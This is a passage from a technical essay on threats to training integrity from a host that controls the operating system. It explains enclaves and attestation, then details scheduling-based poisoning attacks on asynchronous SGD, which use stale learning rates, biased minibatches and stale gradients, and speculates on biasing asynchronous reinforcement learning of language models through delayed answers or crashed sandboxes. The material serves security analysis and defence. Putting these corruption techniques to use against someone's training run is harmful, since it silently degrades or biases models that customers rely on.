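# Threats to training integrity from an adversary who controls the host operating system

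## How a model is trained on a machine someone else controls

A trained model has training integrity if the agreed training procedure could properly have produced it. This comes into question when the person who wants the model does not control the computer that trains it. For example, a hospital that rents processors from a cloud provider sends the provider its program and data and receives the trained model, a file of numbers, in return. The provider runs the rented machine's supervisor software, which consists of the operating system, the hypervisor (the layer that divides one physical machine among several operating systems) and any other privileged software that manages the processors, memory and devices. An attacker who controls this software is a supervisor-level adversary, who may be a dishonest provider, a rogue employee or an intruder who has broken into the provider's systems.

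Models are commonly trained on machines that someone else controls. In *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing*, Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi (2022) distinguish the data owner, the host of the computation, the model owner and the recipient of the results, and think it most likely that these are different parties. How much harm the host can do depends on the arithmetic of training and on the services the training program uses from the machine it runs on.

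### Stochastic gradient descent

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable parameters, or weights, which the usual notation collects under the single letter θ. Each training example pairs an input x with its correct label y, and a loss function measures how far the network's output lies from that label. Training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Nearly all of it uses some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which Maranjyan (2025), in *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data*, traces to a 1951 paper by Robbins and Monro. At step t the program draws a small random sample of B examples, the minibatch, and averages the gradients of their losses:

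g(t) = (1/B) Σ ∇loss(θ(t), xᵢ, yᵢ)

The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the program moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − αg(t)

The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Adam and AdamW, the variants used in much large-scale training, also keep running averages of past gradients, but they repeat the same cycle of drawing a sample, computing the gradient and taking a step.

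Because the minibatch is a random sample, g(t) is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. The standard theory assumes that g(t), averaged over the possible draws, equals the true gradient and that its variance stays below some fixed bound. Both conditions depend on how the program samples, so a party who can influence the sampling can break them without altering any examples.

An epoch is one complete pass over the training set. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, has 50,000 training images, so an epoch takes 391 steps with minibatches of 128. The program shuffles the data at the start of each epoch so that each minibatch is a random mixture. The learning rate usually falls during training, so that later steps make finer adjustments to the weights. In the experiments in *Game of Threads* (Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues, 2020), it starts at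 0.1 and drops by a factor of ten at epoch 150 and again at epoch 250. One known scheduling attack makes a thread use the early learning rate in the last epochs, which moves the weights a hundred times too far for the same gradient.

The random starting weights and the shuffles come from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that derives a long, random-looking sequence from one starting value, the seed. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that sequential SGD is in theory deterministic once the seed, the data and the settings are fixed. Anyone who repeats the run should get the same weights, so a suspicious customer can compare those weights with the delivered model.

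### Several workers, one model

Large training runs divide the work among many workers, which may be threads on one machine or separate machines. In synchronous SGD, a coordinating program sends the current weights to every worker, waits for all their gradients, averages them and takes one step. Each step therefore takes as long as the slowest worker, and some worker is always slow. Maranjyan notes that even identical machines get out of sync because of overheating, hardware faults and network trouble. In asynchronous SGD, workers don't wait for each other. Each one applies its gradient to the shared model as soon as the gradient is ready, reads whatever weights are there and continues.

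A model with a single weight is enough to show the difference. Let the loss be θ²/2, so the gradient is θ and the best weight is 0. Let α be 0.8 and the starting weight θ0 be 1, with no sampling noise. Two workers read θ0, and each computes a gradient of 1.

Under synchronous SGD, the program averages the two gradients and takes one step to θ1 = 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. Both workers then start from 0.2, and the next step gives 0.04. Under asynchronous SGD, worker 1 applies its gradient at once, and the shared weight becomes 0.2. Worker 2 then applies the gradient it computed at θ0, and the weight becomes 0.2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6. The weight is now past the minimum and farther from it than before worker 2's update.

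The staleness of a gradient is the number of updates made to the model between the computing of that gradient and its application. In the example it is 0 for worker 1 and 1 for worker 2. With staleness δ the update rule becomes

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − αg(θ(t−δ))

where g(θ(t−δ)) is the minibatch gradient at the older weights, and δ can differ from one update to the next. Real training chooses its learning rate so that an occasional stale gradient does little harm. In the shared-memory form of the method, which goes back to an algorithm named Hogwild!, threads write to one copy of θ without any locks, and training still converges because threads run at similar speeds on average and most gradients are fresh.

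That reasoning assumes that nobody deliberately arranges the delays. Maranjyan explicitly assumes that computing times may vary with the condition of the system, but not in response to the optimization algorithm. This is reasonable for overheating chips and busy networks, but it excludes the supervisor-level adversary by definition. Under asynchronous SGD, the final weights depend on the data, code, seed and schedule, which is the order and timing in which the host lets the training threads run. Two honest runs can therefore produce different models, so the customer loses the exact reference that sequential SGD provided.

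Most large-scale training is still synchronous, according to Maranjyan, which limits how many current runs an adversary could corrupt through scheduling in this way. That may be changing. In *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel*, Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) trained a 10-billion-parameter language model with every gradient one step old. With a correction for the delay, the model reached the same final loss as a synchronous run. On a 360-million-parameter model, the one-step delay raised the validation loss by 0.278 under the AdamW optimizer but by only 0.012 under Muon, a newer optimizer.

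Asynchrony is also used in reinforcement learning for language models, where a model generates answers, a scoring program grades them, and training favours the answers with high scores. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes systems in which some processors keep generating answers while others update the model, so the training data themselves come from an outdated version. In *DORA* (2026), a system that caps staleness at 3, answers that were one version old passed the grader 55.6% of the time, against 58.9% for fresh ones, and the gap disappeared in comparisons between problems of equal difficulty. These results are encouraging for delays that arise in normal operation, but none of the experiments included a hostile scheduler.

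### What the supervisor software does for a program

A training program cannot run on bare processors. It relies on the supervisor software for a set of services, most of which Costan and Devadas describe in *Intel SGX Explained*, a long technical study of one enclave design:

- Scheduling threads. A machine usually has more threads than processors, so the operating system rotates them every few milliseconds, saving the working state of one and loading that of the next. Nothing in the mechanism prevents a pause of an hour.
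- Mapping memory. Programs use virtual addresses, and tables that the operating system maintains translate them into physical locations, in blocks (pages) of typically 4 kilobytes.
- Handling page faults and interrupts. When a program touches a page that is not in memory, the processor stops it and passes control to the operating system, which fetches the page. Timers and devices stop programs in a similar way.
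- Serving files and network traffic. Training data reach the program through the host.
- Supplying the time of day and some of the randomness from which programs draw their seeds. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, list both among the inputs that a misbehaving host could choose.
- Starting processes and stopping them.

Attacking an unprotected training run is trivial. Privileged software can read and change the memory of any less privileged program, so the host can rewrite the weights directly. Protection removes that power and forces the adversary to corrupt the model through the services in the list, which makes the protected case more interesting.

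### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave is a program or virtual machine whose memory the processor shields from the host. The general name for this technology is "trusted execution environment". Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which Costan and Devadas study, is a fairly simple example.

The host begins the process because it allocates the machine's memory. It has the processor copy the program's initial code and data, page by page, into a reserved region of memory, and the processor computes a cryptographic hash of the contents as they are loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint that would, for practical purposes, be different if the contents changed at all. When the host signals that loading is complete, the processor fixes the hash and stops pages from being added this way. It also blocks the operating system, the hypervisor and attached devices from reading or writing the region.

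Attestation gives the remote customer evidence that these steps took place. The trusted hardware signs a report containing the hash with a key that only the hardware holds, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for that key. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected value. She sends the private training data only after both checks succeed, encrypted under a key that she and the enclave agree on in the same exchange. If the host had loaded a modified training program, the hash would not match and she would not send the data.

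The operating system continues to interrupt the enclave while it runs. When a timer fires or a page is missing, the processor saves the thread's registers in the enclave's memory, replaces them with synthetic values, and hands control to the operating system. The thread later resumes from the saved state. If memory runs short, the operating system can move enclave pages to ordinary memory. Those pages are encrypted, and when they return, the processor detects whether they have been altered or replaced with older copies. The operating system therefore can't read or change the model's weights, but it still controls when each thread runs, for how long, and with how much memory.

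Newer designs shield a whole virtual machine instead of a single program, with much the same division of labour. Reshetova and Bilbao's Linux threat model leaves the host in full control of processor time, memory and network bandwidth. It excludes denial of service because a host can always deny these resources to a guest. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, also excludes attacks on availability in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), its statement of what the technology is for. The paper defines a trusted execution environment by three properties: outsiders cannot view the data in use, alter the data, or alter the code. It concludes from these that "the computations performed are actually the correct computations", and that users can therefore trust the results.

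For most programs that conclusion is sound. If the host pauses a payroll calculation for an hour, the right answer arrives an hour late. In asynchronous SGD, however, pausing one thread changes the weights from which the other threads compute, and so changes the answer. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues based their attack on this. The enclave protects the code and data, but the outcome also depends on races between threads, which the host can influence. Reshetova and Bilbao recognise that the timing of an event can itself be an attack, but they are concerned with the security of the guest's operating system kernel, not the numbers that a program running on it computes.

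### What the adversary controls, sees and cannot reach

*SoK* (2022), a survey of enclave designs by Schneider, Masti and colleagues, sorts attackers into seven kinds. The supervisor-level adversary corresponds to its "system software adversary", which controls memory allocation and scheduling. Someone who attaches instruments to the memory bus or opens the chip belongs to a different category. The table shows what the supervisor-level adversary can do, first on an ordinary machine and then against an enclave that works as designed.

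| | Without an enclave | With an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Everything: weights, gradients, learning rate, code, data, and all the services of the machine | When each thread runs, pauses and ends; memory allocation; page faults and interrupts; delivery of files and messages; the clock and some sources of randomness |
| Observes | Everything in memory | The enclave's initial contents; which pages and cache lines it touches; timing; system calls; when it finishes |
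| Cannot touch | Nothing that software can reach | Memory and registers inside the enclave; code and starting data, without changing the attested hash; the attestation key |

As the observation entries in the right-hand column show, the adversary can see more than a newcomer might expect. By firing interrupts at the right moments, an attacker can advance an enclave one instruction at a time. *On (the Lack of) Code Confidentiality in Trusted Execution Environments* (Puddu, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) lists what such an attacker can record at each stop: whether the program read or wrote memory, roughly where, which page of code it was executing, and how long the interrupted instruction took. These records don't reveal the contents of memory, but the sequence of pages that a training thread touches shows approximately which images it has drawn, because a CIFAR-10 image takes up about 3 kilobytes,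 not much less than a page. If the labels are public, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues assume for some of their attacks, the adversary can work out the make-up of a minibatch and time its attack accordingly. They also assume that the training code is public, which is realistic for anyone using a standard open-source framework.

The entries for what the adversary cannot touch, by contrast, are idealised. ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, judges in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology does not adequately protect data against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and it advises customers who distrust their provider to use a different one. Researchers have repeatedly broken real enclave products. An attack that succeeds even against a perfect enclave is more serious than one that depends on a flaw in a particular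 chip, because no repair to the chip will stop it.

### Three aims

Stealing the training data or the finished model attacks confidentiality, which is a separate subject. An adversary who interferes with the training itself may be seeking any of three results.

The adversary's crudest goal is to lower the model's accuracy. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this an indiscriminate attack, a term from research on data poisoning (the corruption of a model through its training examples). The adversary wants the model to make more mistakes and does not care which ones. For example, the attack would succeed if it made a spam filter sort mail at random. The customer can notice the damage by testing the model on examples held back from training, although a modest loss of accuracy is easy to blame on bad luck or poor settings.

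A focused attack pushes the errors in a direction the adversary chose. A spam filter, for example, might pass spam as legitimate mail but not the reverse. In a ten-class task with balanced data, such as CIFAR-10, a model trained without tampering assigns each label about 10% of the time, so a marked excess of one label suggests bias. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger the adversary picked, in which case it gives the adversary's answer. Ordinary test data will almost never contain the trigger, so a good test score is little evidence that the model has no backdoor.

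The adversary's remaining aim is to delay training. According to Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, earlier work on hostile scheduling considered only this aim, where the adversary slows convergence and the customer either pays for more computing time or gives up. A delay doesn't harm the model if the customer can keep training until it converges. But many customers stop after a set number of epochs or when the money runs out, and if training hasn't converged by then, they get a worse model.

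## Corrupting a model by scheduling its training threads

In 2020 Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues showed that a host able only to pause and resume threads can ruin a model's accuracy, or push its answers towards a label the adversary chooses, without tampering with the data, the code or the enclave's memory. They call these asynchronous poisoning attacks because the effect resembles data poisoning. AsyncShock, an earlier attack on enclaves, also worked through thread scheduling, but it exploited bugs in the program. Asynchronous poisoning needs no bugs, because it exploits races between threads that the training program allows by design.

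The attack targets asynchronous SGD in the Hogwild! style, where every worker thread repeats the same loop. At the start of an epoch, the thread sets its learning rate and shuffles the images. At each step, it draws a minibatch, reads the shared weights, computes a gradient, multiplies it by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the shared weights. The thread keeps the learning rate, minibatch and gradient in its own memory between these operations. If the operating system stops the thread, those values stay the same while the other threads continue training. The adversary can therefore control which value goes out of date by choosing where in the loop to stop the thread.

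### Three uses of a paused thread

The simplest attack exploits an old learning rate. The adversary pauses a thread before the program first lowers the rate, then keeps that thread asleep while the others train. When the thread wakes near the end, it still uses a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.001, so its steps are a hundred times too long. A model with one weight shows why this matters even though each step is in the right direction. Let the loss be 15θ², so that the gradient is 30θ and the best weight is 0. At a rate of 0.001, one step moves the weight from θ to 0.97θ, slightly closer to 0. At a rate of 0.1, one step moves it to −2θ, on the other side of the minimum and twice as far away. Each further step at that rate doubles the distance again.

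This stale-learning-rate attack works only if each thread keeps its own copy of the learning rate and threads don't wait for each other at the end of an epoch. Both conditions held in the program that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked, an example of Hogwild! training published with PyTorch. But the published example kept its learning rate constant, and the attack would not have worked if they hadn't added scheduled reductions. The change is reasonable because such reductions are standard practice.

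To steer the model as well as damage it, the adversary also picks the minibatch. It waits until a thread draws one with too many images of the target label, then pauses the thread before it reads the weights. Near the end of training, the adversary resumes the thread, which reads the current weights and applies a gradient from that minibatch at the old, high learning rate. Each thread can hold only one such minibatch, and the next one it draws will probably be ordinary. For a stronger effect, the adversary pauses several threads this way and releases them one after another.

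This biased-minibatch attack requires the host to know something about what each thread has drawn. In the PyTorch example, the shuffle's seed was a constant in public code, so anyone could work out what every minibatch would contain before training began. If the seed is secret, the host can still learn about the images a thread has drawn by following its page accesses, because the program shuffles only a list of positions and leaves the images where they are in memory. A host that can tell which images share a label, but not what the label means, can still bias the model towards one label without knowing which one.

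The stale-gradient attack does not need an old learning rate. The adversary waits until the rate has reached its final, small value, then pauses N threads, each with a minibatch rich in the same label. It lets all N read the same weights before any of them applies its gradient. Each update is as small as a normal one, but because each gradient is computed without the other threads' updates, they all make the same correction, and the model moves up to N times as far as it should.

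The attack needs lopsided minibatches. Once a model has converged, gradients from ordinary minibatches point in mostly unrelated directions, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that even large numbers of stale ones made no noticeable difference to accuracy. Suppose each thread contributes one gradient, with a part of size c that all the threads share and a random part of size s. Across N threads, the shared parts add up to Nc, but the random parts add up to only about s√N. If c is a tenth of s, the two sums are about equal at 100 threads, and at 400 threads the shared sum is about twice as large. A higher proportion of target images increases c, so the adversary needs fewer threads. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that gradients might also agree without lopsided minibatches just after the learning rate drops, when the model is still readjusting.

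### Why a lopsided minibatch biases the model

An image classifier computes one score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for this task, the gradient for a label's score is p − 1 if the label is correct and p if it is not, where p is the probability the network gave that label. Training subtracts the gradient, so each example raises the score of its correct label and lowers all the others. Over a minibatch, the average gradient for a label's score is the mean probability the network gave that label minus the share of examples that carry it.

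A nearly converged network might give the correct label a probability of 0.9 and divide the other 0.1 equally among the nine wrong ones. In a perfectly balanced minibatch, each label's mean predicted probability and its share of the images are both 10%, so the average gradient for its score is zero. If a minibatch of 64 instead has 19 images with the target label and five with each of the others, the target's mean probability is (19 × 0.9 + 45 × 0.011)/64, or 0.275, and its share is 0.297. The average gradient for the target's score is the difference, −0.022, so the training step raises that score. For each of the other labels the gradient is about +0.002, so the step lowers its score slightly.

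In ordinary training this push has little effect because the learning rate is small and later minibatches lean towards other labels. The adversary applies the push at a hundred times the proper rate and allows no further updates after it. The attack depends on the network's remaining uncertainty, since a network that gave every correct label a probability of exactly 1 would produce no gradient from any minibatch.

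### How often the adversary finds the minibatch it wants

The host cannot put images into a minibatch, so it has to wait for chance to produce a suitable one. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common labels. The number of target images in a minibatch of 64 therefore follows, to a close approximation, a binomial distribution with 64 trials and a probability of 0.1. The expected number is 6.4, and the chance of at least m is

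P(X ≥ m) = Σ C(64, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁶⁴⁻ᵏ, summed over k from m to 64

where C(64, k) is the number of ways of choosing k images out of 64. For m = 19, a share of about 30%, this comes to roughly 1 in 100,000. But a training run draws a great many minibatches. If the learning rate first falls after 200 epochs, as Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues assume in their calculation, the adversary can choose among 200 × 50,000/64 = 156,250 of them. On average about 1.6 of these contain at least 19 target images, and about 6 contain at least 18.

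In their own training runs the rate fell earlier, at epoch 150, which reduces the pool to about 117,000 minibatches. The expected number of suitable minibatches falls to 1.2 with a threshold of 19 images and 4.5 with a threshold of 18. Their main attack with minibatches of 64 uses two threads and so needs two suitable minibatches. At least two turn up in only about a third of runs with the threshold of 19, but in about 94% with the threshold of 18. These figures count a single series of passes over the data. If every worker makes its own passes, as in the loop described above, the number of suitable minibatches grows with the number of workers. The wait for a suitable minibatch is therefore a modest obstacle, which the adversary can reduce further by accepting a slightly weaker bias.

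### Striking at the end

If training continues after a harmful update, the model usually recovers. The loss jumps, then falls again as the honest threads move the weights back towards the minimum, unless the damage was so great that the model never converges again. The adversary therefore has to time the harmful update for the very end of training.

The host is well placed to do this because learning-rate schedules are usually public and it can see when threads finish. In the PyTorch example, the main process waits for all the workers to end and then hands over the model. The adversary lets the honest workers finish, wakes the attack threads, and terminates each one right after its last harmful update, so that no honest step follows. The attack only works if the enclave program tolerates a worker being killed suddenly, but large training systems often do, because machines fail.

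### What the experiments measured

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10. By epoch 350 it classified more than 90% of the 10,000 validation images correctly. They saved this converged model and started every experiment from it. To run many trials automatically, they added code that made the attack threads carry out the harmful updates directly, instead of scheduling the threads to produce them. In the biased-minibatch experiments, the code triggered an update only when a minibatch had the required share of the target label. The results therefore measure what the updates do to a model once the scheduling has succeeded.

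With an old learning rate and ordinary minibatches, each harmful update from a single thread lowered accuracy further. One update seldom wrecked ResNet-18 completely, but a few could reduce it to the accuracy of an untrained network. LeNet-5, a much smaller network, broke down after fewer updates. Chance determined which labels the damaged model favoured.

For the biased-minibatch attack, they measured how often the model predicted the target label (normally about 10% of the time) and averaged the results over ten runs. For three of the ten possible targets, the table shows the settings they considered practical. The expected numbers of suitable minibatches come from the binomial calculation, with the learning rate first falling at epoch 150.

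| Minibatch size | Share of target label | Suitable minibatches expected | Attack threads | Predictions of label 1 when targeted | Label 3 | Label 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 20% | 21 | 4 | 11.1% | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| 64 | 30% | 1.2 | 2 | 32.9% | 26.4% | 36.6% |
| 32 | 40% | 1.3 | 1 | 23.1% | 37.3% | 36.4% |

With minibatches of 64, two threads were enough to raise the target's share of predictions to between 26% and 37%. With minibatches of 128, the effect was much weaker even with four threads, because large samples rarely stray far from the average. Sanchez Vicarte's 2019 master's thesis, an earlier version of the work, reported a bias of up to about twice the normal rate, which also suggests that the effect depends heavily on the settings.

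The bias grew with the target label's share of the minibatch, as expected, until that share reached about half, and then became unpredictable. The oversized learning rate is probably not the cause, because the same thing happened in the stale-gradient experiments, where the rate was small. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suspect that networks handle such extreme minibatches badly because they never occur in normal training. Their explanation of why the attack works is therefore incomplete, although it covers the range that a real adversary could use.

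A customer who tests the model would notice this much damage. Only 10% of the validation images carry the target label, so if the model predicts that label for 36.6% of all validation images, at least 26.6% of its predictions are wrong and its accuracy is at most 73.4%. Weaker attacks would be harder to detect but would achieve less for the adversary. None of the three attacks plants a backdoor.

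In the stale-gradient experiments, the minibatches held 32 images and the target was label 0. The original model had an accuracy of 93% and predicted the target 9.7% of the time. Here too the attack lowered accuracy and biased the model, and it needed fewer threads as the share of target images rose. The thread counts were very different, however. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tested between 100 and 1,000 attack threads for shares of 20% and 30%, between 25 and 600 for a share of 40%, and between 20 and 50 for minibatches made up entirely of target images. Minibatches with a share of nearly 30% are easy to find, since about one in 300 contains nine or more target images. But an attack at that share also needs hundreds of threads, which is a harder condition to meet because the host can only pause threads that the customer's program is already running.

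The researchers tested the enclave separately, on a desktop processor with SGX. They ran their own program, which drew minibatches and accessed the model in the same order as real training but computed no gradients. A modified operating system counted page faults on images of the target label, held one thread when the count passed a threshold, let the other threads finish, and then released it. This confirmed their assumptions that the host can find a minibatch skewed toward the target label and hold a thread on it without seeing into the enclave. But the prototype did not train a full model, and all the accuracy figures come from PyTorch running outside an enclave. At the time, no complete asynchronous training system for SGX was publicly available.

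The two halves fit together well enough to make the attack credible, though a complete demonstration inside an enclave would be stronger evidence. The code that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues released comes a little closer to such a demonstration. It can run the stale-learning-rate and biased-minibatch attacks with a real operating system managing the threads during training, but it can only simulate the stale-gradient attack.

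### Remedies

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues discuss several defences and conclude that no existing one stops all three attacks. The defence with the lowest overhead is to make the threads wait for each other at the end of every epoch. A paused thread then holds up the whole run, so the others cannot move on to a lower learning rate without it. This defeats both attacks that rely on an old rate, but not the stale-gradient attack, which needs only short pauses within an epoch. It also does not protect a run that makes a single pass over its data, which would have to synchronise at some other interval.

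Another option is to keep the learning rate on a parameter server, a central program that stores the weights and applies the workers' gradients. If the host pauses the server, all training stops, so no worker can return with an old rate. Many systems already work this way for other reasons. Chiron, a system built for training inside SGX enclaves, is an exception. It leaves the learning rate with the workers to reduce the server's load, so it remains open to all three attacks. Systems with several parameter servers may also be vulnerable. If each server keeps its own learning rate and the others keep training when one stops, pausing a server is much like pausing a worker. A central learning rate also does not prevent attacks that use stale gradients.

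Limiting staleness gives only partial protection against these attacks. One published scheme makes a worker restart its step if the others have made more than P updates in the meantime. This doesn't help against an old learning rate, because restarting the step does not refresh the rate. It can work against the stale-gradient attack if P is smaller than the number of attack threads, but a suitable value is hard to choose. In a run with 500 workers of equal speed, 499 updates normally arrive between the time a worker reads the weights and the time it applies its own update. If the adversary makes all 500 read the same weights and then apply their gradients in turn, the last gradient is also 499 updates old. A limit strict enough to stop the attack would therefore reject much of the honest work. The attack is effective because its gradients agree with each other, which a staleness limit does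 not measure.

Hiding the program's memory accesses would prevent the host from recognising lopsided minibatches. Known techniques block the page-fault channel used in the prototype, but the host has other accurate ways of observing an enclave. Shuffling only the list of positions is not enough either, because the images themselves have to move. Moving them without revealing the new order takes on the order of n log² n exchanges for n items, which is a lot of computation for a large data set. Even perfect concealment would not stop the simplest attack, in which a host that only wants to lower accuracy pauses a thread without knowing which images the thread has drawn.

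With little overhead, the enclave program could refuse to release the model until every worker had completed its epochs. A thread that the adversary paused before epoch 150 still has more than half its epochs to run when the others finish, so it cannot end normally in time. With this check, the adversary could not stop that thread straight after its harmful update. The check would not expose the stale-gradient attack, because all the threads in that attack are near the end of their work anyway.

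The most complete remedy is to remove the races. Cyclades, a system for asynchronous training with deterministic results, removes them, but it depends on sparse data, where each example affects only a few weights. In a neural network, nearly every example affects nearly every weight. Training methods that tolerate Byzantine workers (workers that may send arbitrary false results) assume that only a limited number are bad, but a hostile operating system can interfere with all of them.

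*Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) points out that fast workers can dominate the total update when the program applies each gradient on arrival. Its method gives less weight to updates from faster workers. This limits what a hostile worker gains by being fast, but a hostile scheduler poses a different problem because it decides which workers are fast.

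### Where training is asynchronous now

Companies train their largest models very differently from Hogwild! on ordinary processors. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is still mostly synchronous, so a paused worker delays the next step without changing it. This may be changing. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides a large cluster into independent learners that run asynchronously and reconcile their weights through a central synchroniser. The resulting models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, even when the experimenters imposed continuous hardware failures. This is good evidence that the method tolerates accidental failures, but an adversary would choose which learner to stop and when.

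Asynchrony is much more common in reinforcement learning. A language model's answers vary greatly in length, so a synchronous system leaves most of its processors idle until the longest answer is complete. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, gave three quarters of their processors to generating answers and the rest to training, and let each group work without waiting for the other. Training took as little as 36% of a synchronous system's time, with about the same final accuracy.

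Other large models have also been trained asynchronously. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way with volunteers' computers around the world, and they name Tülu 3 and Llama 4 as earlier large models trained asynchronously. *GLM-5* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describe asynchronous reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve production jobs that processed more than 80 million attempts at tasks, on up to 1,920 processors for training and 8,576 for generation.

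Nobody appears to have published a scheduling attack on a system of this kind. The closest literature is on asynchronous federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. The attackers in *SecureAFL* (2026) are participants who send malicious updates. How much of the 2020 work carries over can therefore only be inferred from the designs.

The stale-learning-rate attack does not directly apply to these systems, because a trainer updates the model and the workers that generate answers have no learning rate that could become stale. Fu and colleagues also kept the rate constant after a short warm-up, so an old value would have matched the current one. The data, however, can become stale, and training on too many answers from earlier versions of the model can lead to bad updates.

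Fu and colleagues measured the effect by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on answers up to a fixed number of versions old. The synchronously trained model scored 42.0% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. With a limit of four versions and the standard training objective, the score fell to 23.3%. With an objective that accounts for which version produced each answer, it was 42.2% at a limit of four, 41.0% at eight, and 36.9% with no limit. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because these are single runs and the standard objective did better at eight versions than at four. *Stale but Stable* (2026) also found that asynchronous updates become more fragile as staleness grows, especially late in training. Delay alone can evidently harm these models, although the corrected objective removes most of the harm.

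Developers limit staleness for this reason, but their rules differ.

| System | Limit | Treatment of older answers |
|---|---|---|
| AReaL | 4 versions for programming, 8 for mathematics | The controller stops requesting new answers when too many are outstanding |
| INTELLECT-2 | Normally 2 steps; tests up to 4 showed no loss | The system usually rejects answers from outdated versions |
| GLM-5 | A fixed threshold on the oldest version used in an answer | The trainer discards the whole answer |
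| Motif 3 | 1 step | The trainer discards the answer, and waits if too few are ready |
| Solar Open 2 | A threshold for each token (a word or piece of a word) | The trainer ignores stale tokens, and drops the answer if too few are fresh |

A limit that works under normal conditions may not bind a hostile host. AReaL's controller issues a new request only if

⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η

where N is the number of answers requested so far, including the new one, B is the number used in each training step, i is the current version of the model, η is the permitted staleness, and the brackets mean rounding down. With B = 500 and η = 4, a model at version 10 has used 5,000 answers, and the controller may have requested up to 7,500. The rule therefore allows 2,500 outstanding answers. In normal operation this keeps them fairly recent, but it does not limit the age of any particular one. If the host held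 back a single answer, the trainer could continue with the others and receive that one many versions later. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* makes the same distinction about its own threshold, which controls the amount of outstanding work and sets no strict bound on each answer's staleness.

The same work divides an answer's staleness into two parts. If version v(t) of the model produced token t, the answer was complete at version c, and the trainer used it at version j, then

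average staleness = average of (c − v(t)) + (j − c)

The first term is the delay during generation, which the host can lengthen by slowing the processors. The second is the time spent waiting for the trainer, which the host can lengthen by slowing delivery. Rules that check each answer's age, such as those of GLM-5 and Motif 3, prevent very old answers from reaching the trainer in either case.

However, because those checks discard old answers, the host can remove answers it doesn't want just by delaying them until they expire. This would resemble the biased-minibatch attack, in which the adversary also selects from honest material. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes one such training system. Its buffer between generation and training determines which groups of answers reach the trainer, and the system discards groups that exceed the staleness limit. A host that controls the timing of deliveries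 would have considerable influence over that buffer.

Selection by timing already happens by accident. Short answers finish first, so a trainer that takes answers in order of arrival begins with too many short ones, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* warns that the model may then learn a false connection between length and reward. *LoongSage* (2026) describes a similar drift towards shorter answers. The convergence analysis in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) excludes systems that filter answers by completion time because they can favour short responses. Length is also one of the easiest properties for a host to observe, since longer answers take longer to generate.

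A host could interfere in a similar way by crashing sandboxes, the isolated environments where a model works while learning to write software. Sandboxes sometimes crash for reasons unrelated to the model, and GLM-5's trainer excludes attempts that ended this way. If more than half of a group of attempts at the same problem remain, the trainer duplicates some of them to fill the gaps. Otherwise, it drops the group. This is sensible when crashes are random, but the training method compares each attempt with its group's average. A host that could choose which sandboxes crash would therefore change both which attempts count and the average used to judge the rest.

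Some existing safeguards would make selection harder. Jaghouar and colleagues did not trust the volunteers who generated answers for INTELLECT-2, so they derived each volunteer's problems from a fixed seed and checked that the volunteer had used them. This prevents volunteers from picking easy problems, but it does not control whose answers arrive in time, and the design assumes that the training computers are trustworthy. Solar Open 2's developers generate several batches' worth of answers before the first training step, sort the waiting answers by length, and draw each batch evenly from the whole range. A host could no longer easily skew the lengths, but if it could recognise answers on a particular subject, it could still delay them.

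## What has been proved about delayed updates

*The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory* (Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov, 2018) proved limits on how far a hostile scheduler can slow asynchronous SGD, two years before Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues published their attacks. Its theorems and most later ones concern convergence, meaning how many updates training needs to get close to a minimum of the loss. They show how small the learning rate must be to withstand delays, but offer much less protection against a host that tries to produce a particular wrong model.

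### The adversarial scheduler

In the 2018 model, n threads update one shared copy of the weights without locks, as in Hogwild!. A scheduler decides which thread performs the next operation on the shared memory. Its decisions can depend on the algorithm and every random choice the threads have made so far, and it may permanently stop up to n − 1 of them. Computer scientists call such a scheduler a strong adaptive adversary. In one respect it is stronger than a real host, which has to infer an enclave's random choices from page accesses and timing.

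The maximum delay, τmax, is the largest number of other training steps that can overlap with any single step. If the host pauses a thread between its read and its write while the other threads make 5,000 updates, τmax is at least 5,000. In principle, only the length of the run limits τmax.

### What one late gradient can do

The lower bound needs only two threads and a single weight x. The loss is f(x) = x²/2, so the gradient is x and the best weight is 0. Alistarh and colleagues add random noise to the gradient, but the argument works without it. An honest step gives

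x(t+1) = x(t) − αx(t) = (1 − α)x(t)

Both threads read the starting weight x0 and compute the gradient x0. The scheduler pauses thread 2 and lets thread 1 make τ updates, which bring the weight to (1 − α)^τ x0. It then wakes thread 2, which subtracts αx0:

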